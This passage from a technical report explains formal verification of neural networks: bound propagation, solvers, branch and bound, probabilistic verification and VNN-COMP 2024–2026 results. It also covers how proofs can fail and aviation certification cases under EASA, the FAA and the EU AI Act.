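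PyRAT, a verifier that the French research organisation CEA has developed since 2019, offers several such shapes. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe boxes, which correspond to interval arithmetic, and zonotopes, which record how different quantities depend on the same errors. For the loan application, a zonotope gives

*y* = 0.294 + 0.02*e*₁ + 0.26*e*₂ − 0.034*e*₃,

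where each *e* can take any value from −1 to 1. Here *e*₁ is the error in income, *e*₂ the error in the repayment record, and *e*₃ the uncertainty from replacing the second unit with straight lines. The lowest value is again −0.02. The formula also shows that an error in the repayment record can move the score 13 times as far as an equal error in income, which tells the provider which data to check more carefully.

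PyRAT returns one of four results: the property is true, the property is false (with a counterexample), unknown, or timeout. It searches for counterexamples using random inputs and adversarial attacks, because bound propagation alone can rarely show that a property is false.

### Solvers and branch and bound

The first verifiers for neural networks instead translated the whole question into logic. A solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) looks for a counterexample by making assumptions and checking them with arithmetic. For the loan application, it could assume that *x*₁ is at least *x*₂. A refusal would then require a repayment record of 0.25 or less, which contradicts the minimum of 0.26. If *x*₁ is below *x*₂, a refusal would require *x*₁ + *x*₂ to be 0.5 or less, but the sum is at least 0.72. Neither case allows a refusal, so no counterexample exists. In larger problems, the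 solver records combinations of assumptions that led to a contradiction and avoids them later.

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable *b* that must be 0 or 1. With *z* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, the second unit becomes four inequalities:

*h*₂ ≥ 0, *h*₂ ≥ *z*, *h*₂ ≤ 0.48*b*, *h*₂ ≤ *z* + 0.08(1 − *b*).

They force *h*₂ to equal *z* when *b* = 1 and 0 when *b* = 0. An optimisation program can then search for the lowest score. Allowing *b* to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the linear relaxation again.

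Both approaches are slow on large networks. Most leading verifiers now combine fast bound propagation with splitting, a method called branch and bound:

1. The verifier calculates bounds on the output for the whole perturbation set.
2. If the bounds settle the question for that set, it is finished with it.
3. If not, it splits the set into smaller parts and repeats the calculation for each.
4. It stops when it has proved every part or found a counterexample in one.

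The choice of split greatly affects how many calculations a proof needs. Interval arithmetic alone could prove the loan example if the verifier kept halving the range of incomes, but it would need 31 calculations and end with 16 slices. Linear relaxation with a split on the second unit needed three calculations. Splitting the inputs works well for a network with five inputs, but a small colour picture has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would give more parts than any computer could process. Verifiers therefore usually split on units for image models. A network that uses only units like these becomes a linear formula once the verifier has fixed every unit as active or inactive. Branch and bound is therefore complete for such networks, meaning that it always reaches a verdict if given unlimited time.

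The verifier α,β-CROWN, whose development is led by a team at the University of Illinois, runs this method on graphics processors, which can handle many parts at the same time. It also adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to tighten the bounds and includes the conditions from each split in the calculation.

### One specification for several verifiers

No verifier is best at everything, and each has its own input rules. CAISAR, another CEA project, lets a user write a property once and send it to several tools. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) describes connections to PyRAT, the verifier Marabou, general SMT solvers and a tool for support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Users can also state a property for a chain of models, where each model's output is the next one's input. For the heart monitor, this would help if one model cleaned the signal and another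 classified it.

CAISAR also includes a testing tool, AIMOS, which changes inputs in ways that should have a predictable effect on the output. Girard-Satabin and colleagues used it to test whether mirroring the inputs to the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks also mirrored their advice. When the original advice was "clear of conflict", the advice for the mirrored input agreed with it in only 89.7% of cases.

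*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes how CAISAR builds on Why3, a mature system for proving ordinary programs correct. CAISAR can move parts of a property into the network file, so that a verifier with a limited input language can still handle them. Cordeiro and colleagues name one comparable project, the language Vehicle, which can pass a result about a network to Agda, a program for checking mathematical proofs. An engineer can then use that result in a proof about the whole system.

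### Why exact verification is hard

Lemesle and colleagues note that exact analysis of networks with such units is NP-complete. The reason is that a network can encode a logic puzzle. In the problem 3-SAT, somebody lists conditions such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether any choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit

max(0, *c* − *a* − *b*)

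gives 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network with one such unit per condition can add up the failures, and a few more units can rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A verifier that can always tell whether the sum ever reaches 0 can therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle.

However, anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. These two facts make deciding whether a counterexample exists NP-complete. No known method solves all such problems in a time that grows only moderately with their size.

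In practice, the difficulty of a proof depends mainly on how many units are undecided, meaning that they could be either active or inactive within the perturbation set. With 20 undecided units there are about a million combinations, and with 50 about a million billion, but bounds usually rule out most of these at once. In the loan example, no unit is undecided for errors below 0.1, so linear relaxation is exact there. A provider can make a proof easier without weakening the guarantee by choosing a smaller network or a training method that leaves fewer units undecided. Choosing a smaller perturbation set also makes the proof easier, but it weakens the guarantee.

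NP-completeness describes the worst case, so some large problems may still be solvable. The annual verification competition, VNN-COMP, includes 100 networks built from random 3-SAT puzzles with up to 100 variables. In 2026, four verifiers solved all of them.

### Proving a limit on the failure rate

An ordinary verifier gives a single yes-or-no result for the whole perturbation set. When the result is no, a provider may still want to know how much of the set fails. A probabilistic verifier calculates bounds on the probability of failure, given a probability distribution over the inputs.

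Suppose in the loan example all errors of up to 0.16 are equally likely. The repayment record then lies between 0.24 and 0.56. The verifier halves this range and proves that the bank always lends in the upper half, which accounts for 50% of the probability. It then does the same with the lower half, and so on. After four halvings, it has proved approval for 93.75% of the probability, so the probability of refusal is at most 6.25%. The next halving cuts the remaining piece at 0.25. The bank refuses everyone below that value and lends to everyone above it, so the probability of refusal is exactly 3.125%.

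*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) presents a probabilistic verifier. It distinguishes sound methods, whose limits are certain, from "probably sound" methods, whose limits hold only with a stated confidence. In a study of ACAS Xu, the paper's sound method took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier one. Probabilistic verification is harder in theory than ordinary verification because the verifier has to measure the failing region as well as find it.

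The same tool can prove group fairness properties, for example that a disadvantaged group's approval rate is at least 80% of an advantaged group's. The proof removes the sampling error in the model's decisions, but the lender still needs data to describe the applicant population, and the result is only as accurate as that description.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) samples inputs to locate the boundary between safe and unsafe regions and splits the input space accordingly. The samples only guide the search, so the final limits are still guaranteed. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) instead uses samples to estimate the ranges inside the network and puts these estimates into a linear relaxation. The result holds only at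 a chosen confidence level, but the method gives information on competition problems that formal verifiers could not settle.

A proved limit on the failure rate would suit the probabilistic thresholds in Article 9 of the AI Act better than an ordinary proof. The provider could set a threshold of 4% in advance and prove that the loan model's failure rate stays below it, but the provider would have to justify the assumption that all errors are equally likely.

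### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP runs all verifiers on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the limits for one benchmark should total at most about six hours. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing.

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. In 2024, PyRAT came second and Marabou third, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. A year later, NeuralSAT from George Mason University took second place ahead of PyRAT. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 2,575 solved instances for the winner on 16 regular benchmarks, 2,437 for NeuralSAT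 and 2,092 for PyRAT.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the four highest-ranked tools:

| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of instances solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% |
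| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% |

Vibecheck was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI programming assistant Claude Code. It gave no wrong answers on the regular benchmarks.

The overall share somewhat overstates how well the tools perform, since almost a third of the instances come from one benchmark with a very small network. Without that benchmark, the winner solved 90.9%. The competition also included a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, which runs an attack and then bound propagation without splitting. It solved 46% of the instances but found only 544 proofs. Splitting is therefore far more important for proofs than for counterexamples.

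The next table shows the winner's results by type of network. A parameter is a weight or one of the added constants.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 61.5% |
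| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 seconds | 80.0% |
| Image networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 80.0% |
| Image network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 88.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 100% |

A provider should not expect the same shares on its own test data. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the vision transformers, the α,β-CROWN team removed images that simple bound propagation could settle. VGG-16 had only 18 instances, and in some of them only one pixel could change.

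### What current tools can and cannot handle

Networks with few inputs are the easiest to verify. When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu properties, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the limit of about two minutes. A credit model of similar size should be no harder. Tools can also prove monotonicity. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 instances in a benchmark that includes monotonicity properties and covers networks for computer systems with up to 37 million parameters. On a new benchmark that tests ACAS Xu networks for monotonicity, the tools found a counterexample in every instance, so the results do not show whether they could prove the property where it holds.

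For image models, the size of the permitted disturbance often limits verification more than the size of the model does. In one benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves forward by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The best tools solved 99% of the instances, but a robot's camera moves much further in use. Results are more encouraging for disturbances learned by a generative model. In a benchmark that joins a generative model of slanted handwriting to a digit classifier, six tools solved all 72 instances.

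The traffic-sign networks show that the type of unit also matters. Their weights and signals can only be +1 or −1, which saves energy in a car. The tools found counterexamples for up to 36 of the 45 instances but did not prove any instance robust.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify than other networks of similar size. Their attention mechanism multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and straight lines approximate these products less closely than they approximate a simple unit. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and the permitted change was one brightness step out of 255. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while the winner proved 123. ACT's result could be a real advance, but the benchmark contains hardly any instances with known counterexamples, so it would not expose a tool that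 wrongly declared everything proved. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves verifying a language model that writes text. The sentence classifiers in the table come closest. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if the chatbot is a robot. The proof covers only the small network, and only for inputs inside a box around the numbers for reworded versions of a known sentence. Another rewording might fall outside the box. A language model with eight billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as the vision transformers, so a provider that builds on one has to rely on tests for the model itself.

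Many credit models are ensembles of decision trees rather than neural networks. Each tree checks conditions such as whether income is below €33,000 and returns a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all its trees. Suppose an applicant's income lies between €31,500 and €38,500, and the bank lends if the sum is above zero. One tree returns −0.3 below €33,000 and 0.5 otherwise. Another returns 0.4 below €36,000 and −0.2 otherwise. Adding the two lowest values gives −0.5, but this doesn't show that the bank would ever refuse, because no income produces both values. The two thresholds divide the applicant's possible incomes into three ranges, with sums of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3, so the bank lends at every income between €31,500 and €38,500.

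A single decision tree is easy to verify, since the verifier only has to list the outputs the tree can reach. Verifying a large ensemble of trees is as hard in the worst case as verifying a neural network, because a small tree can represent one clause of a 3-SAT formula, and the sum of the trees' outputs then counts the unsatisfied clauses. The same methods apply to both: quick bounds, splitting and mixed-integer programming. VNN-COMP covers only neural networks, so its results do not show how large an ensemble current tools can handle.

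### Training a network that can be verified

Networks trained in the ordinary way are usually hard to verify. Certified training reduces both the error on the training examples and the worst error that bound propagation allows. For the loan applicant, ordinary training would use the score of 0.3, while certified training with interval arithmetic would use the lower bound of −0.26 and change the weights to raise it. This makes the network more robust and its bounds tighter, which makes the later proof easier.

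Interval bounds overestimate the worst-case error, so training on them alone makes a network less accurate. Newer methods combine the error from interval bounds with the error from adversarial attacks. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way, which they describe as state of the art. The verifier α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to check each of 10,000 test images per network.

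| Image set and largest change per colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
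| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Certified networks are much less accurate. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they reach only about 57% accuracy on normal pictures and 35% certified accuracy. The best defended model in the AutoAttack comparison reaches 93.6% on normal pictures and 75.28% under attack. Only the 35% is guaranteed, but a provider would have to accept many more errors on normal pictures to get that guarantee. For most products that would be a bad trade, since errors on normal inputs also harm people. A credit model with a few meaningful inputs may lose much less accuracy, although results on pictures cannot show how much.

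The timeouts also affect the comparison between networks. At 2/255, the wide network looks less robust than the standard one. If all unfinished instances were robust, however, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network. The wide network may therefore be more robust, and the verifier may have run out of time before proving it. The 2,994 timeouts for the six networks alone took about 35 days of computing.

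### How a proof can be wrong

A correct proof holds for every input in the set, but the program that produces proofs can make mistakes. Rounding is one source of error, since even the order of additions can change the last digits of a result. This rarely matters unless a score lies very close to the threshold, but verifiers and attacks search for such cases.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, violating the property on one computer but not on another. They published two rankings, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a deviation of a millionth. Under the second, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more proofs by other tools counted as wrong. The number of wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for the tool CORA and from 0 to 19 for the tool NNV. For 2026, the organisers required every counterexample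 to lie exactly within the permitted inputs and checked its output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that violated the property only within a small tolerance could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on details of the calculation.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors by always rounding in the pessimistic direction. PyRAT does this on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors, which it needs for large networks. A provider that reports a PyRAT proof should therefore state which type of processor it used.

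Verifiers also contain bugs. In 2024, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that the competition version of Marabou was unsound on vision transformers. Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which could report that no solution existed when counterexamples should have existed. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such result, NeuralSAT had 94, and the new tool Agate had 955. Agate's developer attributes its total partly to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

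Some wrong answers come from the method itself. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these results unsound. On a benchmark of image generators, it reported nine proofs, one more than any other tool, and received two penalties.

To find such faults, the organisers use networks with known answers, such as the 3-SAT networks. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find, and a tool that claims a proof where a counterexample exists is faulty. A provider could run its verifier on both before relying on it.

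A proof can also be correct but concern a different model from the one in use. Suppose the provider retrains the loan model slightly, and the second unit becomes max(0, *x*₁ − 0.9*x*₂). The applicant with *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.26 now has a score of −0.006, and the bank refuses the loan, although the old proof covered these values. Moving the heart monitor's network to a chip that stores fewer digits can have the same effect. Researchers often simplify a network to make it verifiable. The vision transformers in the competition use a simpler form of normalisation than usual, and the object detector has a much smaller core than the original. A proof about a simplified model does not apply to the product unless somebody proves that the two agree.

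### Certificates that others can check

False counterexamples are easy to catch, because anyone can run the network on them. A false proof leaves no such trace. The remedy is for the verifier to write down its reasoning in a form that a separate, much simpler program can check. For the loan example, the certificate would list two cases:

- *x*₁ ≥ *x*₂: take twice the inequality *x*₂ ≥ 0.26, which gives *y* ≥ 0.02.
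- *x*₁ < *x*₂: add the inequalities *x*₁ ≥ 0.46 and *x*₂ ≥ 0.26, which gives *y* ≥ 0.22.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover all inputs and that the sums are right. This check does not depend on how the verifier found the split or the multipliers. In larger networks the multipliers come from an optimisation that may be imprecise, but Lemesle and colleagues point out that any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, though a poor choice can make it too weak for the proof. The checker can also calculate with exact fractions, which removes the rounding problem from this step.

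VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, though its organisers called requiring them a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. One obstacle is the certificates' size, because a proof with a million cases needs a certificate with a million entries. The checker also needs the network's weights, so the limits on a notified body's access to them apply here too.

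## Experience from projects that used proofs for certification

Aviation has gone further than any other sector in trying formal verification on neural networks with the aim of certifying them. Aviation authorities already accepted formal methods for ordinary software, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). DO-333, a 2011 supplement to the main standard for airborne software, covers their use.

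Aviation also grades each piece of software by the harm its failure could cause, on five levels from A (catastrophic) through D (minor) to E (no effect on safety). So far, the authorities have been willing to consider neural networks only at the lower levels.

### Collision avoidance

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system took its advice from a very large table, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. The table also made the networks easier to check, because engineers could look up the advice a network should give.

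In 2017, researchers proved properties of these networks with Reluplex, an early SMT-based verifier. For example, *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* reports proofs that a network gives no unnecessary turning advice and no strong alert when the other aircraft is far above or below. The method could handle only properties that combine variables linearly. It could therefore handle "the other aircraft is more than 5 kilometres away", because distance is an input, but not "the two aircraft will pass at least 150 metres apart", because the passing distance depends on the sines and cosines of their directions.

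These proofs were research on a prototype, not part of an application for approval. Each proof covered a single piece of advice, so none showed that two aircraft would stay apart over a whole encounter. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later chose drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu as one of three test cases for its research project MLEAP, alongside speech recognition for air traffic control and visual inspection for maintenance.

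*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes an analysis of another collision-avoidance network, this one from Boeing. Cofer, who works for the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, and two colleagues analysed the network with the verifier Marabou. They confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that flies in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. But they also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The second result is probably more useful to a developer, because it identifies a situation in which the network needs correction.

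In a related demonstration, Collins used a monitor so that it did not have to rely on the network being correct. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and could switch to a conventional backup planner if the network's plan looked unsafe. The engineers also tried this setup with a deliberately defective network.

### Bearing wear and the ForMuLA project

Of these projects, ForMuLA ("Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance") involved an authority most closely, since EASA carried it out with Collins. Learning assurance is EASA's term for showing that a developer has found and corrected the errors in a training process. The partners published the outcome in April 2023, and EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises it.

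The system is a neural network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground to plan replacements. If the estimate is too high, the bearing may wear out before they replace it, and if it is too low, the airline throws away a good part. Ladner and colleagues mention that such estimates could also inform pilots during flight, but ForMuLA covered only maintenance.

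Collins also contributed three such networks to the annual verification competition, with three types of property:

- **Robustness.** Small changes in the readings around a known case must not change the estimate too much.
- **Monotonicity.** When readings shift steadily by 5% to 20%, the estimate must move in the expected direction. For example, faster-growing signs of wear should not lengthen the estimated life.
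- **If-then rules.** When the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a matching range. An engineer might require at least 1,000 hours for a bearing whose readings all look new.

Engineers can write such rules because they know how bearings wear out. The second and third types require more than stability. A network that always output "500 hours" would be perfectly robust, but it would violate an if-then rule that required 1,000 hours.

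In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) wanted properties that hold for every possible input. They replaced these with local properties around the points of the test dataset, since existing verifiers could handle local properties. For each point, they combined abstract interpretation, which can prove the property, with simulations that search for a counterexample. They report that the results confirm the approach is applicable.

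The replacement weakens the guarantee because it leaves gaps between the test points. If one test bearing has a vibration reading of 2.0 and the next has 2.4, proofs for changes of up to 5% do not cover a bearing with a reading of 2.2. Kirov and colleagues leave for future work how closely the local properties approximate the global ones.

EASA concluded that formal methods can be used to assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key objectives in its guidance. It also found that the tools need further development to handle larger models and a wider range of applications, and it did not recommend any particular tool. These conclusions are about the method and are not an approval of the bearing network. EASA's summary gives no working hours, computing times or share of successful proofs, so another company could not use it to estimate the cost of a similar project.

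*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a more recent model for engine wear, designed so that a solver could analyse it without approximation. Its damage estimate is monotonic by design, because it is a sum of non-negative steps and so can never fall. The developers set out four properties, including monotonicity and a limit on the range of outputs, but ran no solver and claim no certification. They also acknowledge that one property, which concerns the end of an engine's life, does not cover failures that the model does not register.

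The paper does cite two completed proofs for other models of this type. Arnett and colleagues proved a stability-related property of a controller with an SMT solver, and later verified that a navigation system kept a drone within a safety corridor.

### Evidence the US authority accepted

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes an agreement between the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Collins on the evidence needed for a neural network in the cockpit. The compact network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a function of low criticality, which is at level D because the pilot always decides whether to follow the advice.

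The company first submitted a paper on the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules, and recorded the agreement in an "issue paper", which the FAA uses for questions that its rules do not yet cover. Although the network was only a small part of the software, the FAA did not relax the requirements.

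Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof among this evidence. The clearest regulatory success in aviation therefore rests on data and tests, while the best-documented proofs come from projects that did not seek approval. The FAA would not necessarily reject a proof, but tests were apparently enough at level D. A proof would be more valuable at the higher levels, where the authorities do not yet accept neural networks.

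The FAA is also sponsoring wider research. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) evaluates current methods for verifying and validating such systems. In another report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues, most of them at GE Aerospace, developed an approach to safety assurance and illustrated it with a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway.

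### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Annex I of the AI Act lists the laws on medical devices in Section A and those on aviation, rail and motor vehicles in Section B. Only a few provisions of the Act apply directly to high-risk systems under Section B, including the rule that classifies them and a new article on tests in real-world conditions. The requirements on robustness, testing and documentation apply to these systems through the rules of each sector, so an aircraft manufacturer does not follow the conformity assessment that applies to the heart monitor.

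The AI Act affects aviation through Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on aviation safety. Article 108 of the AI Act amended this regulation so that the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. The Digital Omnibus added the same duty to seven more articles of the regulation. According to its recitals, the Commission must respect the technical features of aviation and must not interfere with the sector's existing authorities and procedures. EASA and the national aviation authorities therefore remain in charge, and manufacturers do not need a notified body under the AI Act.

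"Taken into account" is a fairly weak phrase. For machinery, which is now also in Section B, the Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and sets a deadline, but it does neither for aviation. The machinery rules must also reflect Article 17 on quality management, while the aviation amendments refer only to Articles 8 to 15.

### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA began drafting its rules before the Omnibus. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the AI Act. According to EASA, the specifications are meant to support AI in the areas of aviation that Article 108 covers, and possibly in others later. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and bring the general framework into the regulations for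 each area.

EASA (2026) gave an overview of its work at a conference of aviation authorities in September. The overview includes the first proposal but not the second, and it lists a proposed third issue of EASA's AI Concept Paper, dated 3 June 2026. The concept papers describe the evidence EASA expects from applicants while there are no binding rules yet. EASA enforces these expectations through special conditions for individual products.

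Under the second issue, from March 2024, EASA would initially accept only systems that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and no neural networks at level A or B, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain. Applicants have to test the model on independent data and give a "quantifiable" limit on how much worse it may perform on new inputs. A proof could add to the evidence on robustness, but EASA was still exploring formal methods as a way to comply. EASA's September overview calls for robustness testing and does not mention formal methods.

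EASA also drew on the MLEAP project, which examined whether data are representative, whether models work on new inputs and how robust the models are. MLEAP used the ForMuLA results, and its findings informed the 2024 guidance and EASA's rulemaking. Proofs have thus influenced EASA's thinking, but EASA has not made them a requirement.

The first formal approvals under this approach were due by the end of 2025, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA's September overview names no approved system.

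### The industry standard ED-324

Aviation authorities usually rely on technical standards from industry, much as the AI Act relies on harmonised standards. EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing the standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Their joint committee has existed since 2019.

In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard was still a draft in early December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives 31 December as the new target. The committee next meets on 7 December. Guidance on use cases and other supporting information should follow by the end of June 2027.

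ED-324 divides development into two stages. The developer first trains the model and verifies it against its requirements, then builds it into the aircraft's software or hardware and checks that it still performs as before. The second check also matters for proofs, because a proof may no longer hold after the network moves to different hardware.

The first edition will cover only levels C and D. The committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for the two highest levels. In a 2023 presentation, however, Cofer argued that a simple network could qualify for any level up to A if it has a few well-defined numerical inputs, each with a fixed range. The developer would have to justify the absence of unintended behaviour with formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Networks that process images could not yet meet these conditions.

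The FAA has a different concern, that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished model. The same criticism applies to a quality management standard such as EN 18286. In meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence, including the expected error and the sensitivity of the output to changes in the input. A proof that bounds how much the output can change would be direct evidence about sensitivity. It would not help with the expected error, which the developer has to measure on data.

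### Few cases outside aviation

There appears to be no published case in rail, cars or medical devices that, like ForMuLA, has a named system, written properties and an authority's judgement on the proofs. The Scania system for detecting attacks on a vehicle's network went through controls and tests, not proofs. The literature on industrial control mainly discusses which properties and methods would be suitable.

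A common obstacle to formal verification is that the system was not designed for it. One example is a fault detector for reaction wheels, which turn a satellite. It combines conventional data processing with neural networks. Its developers could not verify the whole algorithm, so they looked only at the local robustness of the networks. A manufacturer that wants a proof about the complete heart monitor would have to plan for it before choosing the filters and the network.

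Finance has properties that suit formal verification, but hardly any certification cases. *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) presents a way to certify that a trained network is monotonic in selected inputs. It cites the EU's capital rules for banks and a 2023 European Banking Authority report on machine learning in credit risk models. These references show why a lender might want such a certificate, but they are not evidence that a supervisor has accepted one.

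One reason may be that lenders often do not need a separate proof. Common software for ensembles of decision trees can enforce monotonicity during training by rejecting any split that would make the score move the wrong way. The model's construction then guarantees monotonicity, as with the engine-wear model, although an examiner still has to trust the training software. Fairness between groups is harder to guarantee this way. Researchers can prove it for an assumed population, but there seems to be no public example of an authority assessing a hiring or credit model on the basis of such a proof.

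### The Fraunhofer IKS framework

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute for safe AI systems, has proposed a framework specifically for the AI Act. (Fraunhofer IAIS, which wrote the assessment catalogue, is a different institute.) The framework starts from the observation that several companies usually contribute to one AI system, so each has to know what it must demonstrate (Heidemann, Herd et al., 2024, *The European Artificial Intelligence Act*).

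The framework works in four steps:

1. It assigns measurable qualities to each article of the Act. For Article 15 these include functional correctness, robustness and fault tolerance.
2. For each quality, it defines a contract for every company involved. The contract lists assumptions, which others have to fulfil, and guarantees, which the company itself has to fulfil.
3. It turns the contracts into technical requirements between the companies.
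4. It arranges the guarantees in a tree of claims and smaller claims. At the end of each branch is a piece of evidence, such as a document or a test report.

Engineers have long used such trees to argue that a car or a railway signal is safe. A formal proof would fit well at the end of a branch because it has the same structure as a contract, in which the output satisfies one condition if the input satisfies another. For the heart monitor, the electrode maker could guarantee that electrical hum stays below a certain strength, and the network developer could assume this limit in a robustness proof.

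Heidemann and colleagues apply the framework to three examples: traceability in an automated parking system, fairness in a robot's detection of people, and explainability in a brain-computer interface. The examples, presented as practical use cases, are illustrations without measured results, formal proofs or a response from an authority. None covers robustness.

The contracts also leave difficult questions open. In the robot example, the developer guarantees that the model "is not biased" towards any protected group, but the contract gives no measure or limit for bias. In the brain-computer example, sufficient accuracy and robustness are assumptions, and they cover only the training data. A complete tree could therefore look convincing even if nobody had shown that the classifier is robust in use. The framework helps companies divide the work, but these examples don't test its usefulness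 in a real conformity assessment.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Task | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advice to avoid collisions | Safety properties proved | Research prototype; test case for EASA's MLEAP |
| Boeing network | Turns to avoid collisions | One property held, another failed | No response reported |
| ForMuLA | Remaining life of bearings | Stability, robustness and monotonicity checked | EASA considers the method usable but wants better tools |
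| Cruising altitude | Advice to pilots | Data and tests | FAA agreed on the evidence |
| Engine-wear model | Remaining life of engines | Properties stated, no solver run | No certification claimed |
| Fraunhofer IKS examples | Parking, inspection, brain signals | Argument trees without results | No response reported |

The cases mostly fit the expectation that proofs succeed for small models with few, physically meaningful inputs and a written specification. Both collision-avoidance systems fit it well. The bearing network has many more inputs because it processes a series of readings, but each reading has a physical meaning and engineers could write down what the network should do. This suggests that a clear specification matters more than a very small number of inputs. With so many inputs, however, the guarantee for the bearing network holds only around the test points.

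Selection explains part of the pattern. Researchers chose ACAS Xu and the bearing network because they expected the tools to cope with them, so these successes do not show how often a company with an ordinary product would succeed. If ten companies attempted a proof and only the two that succeeded published, readers would see two successes and no failures. The counterexample in the Boeing network is valuable partly because such findings are seldom made public. In some cases, the public may learn only that a project exists. Girard-Satabin and colleagues, for example, mention an industrial system that they used to develop the CAISAR platform but were "unable to further discuss".

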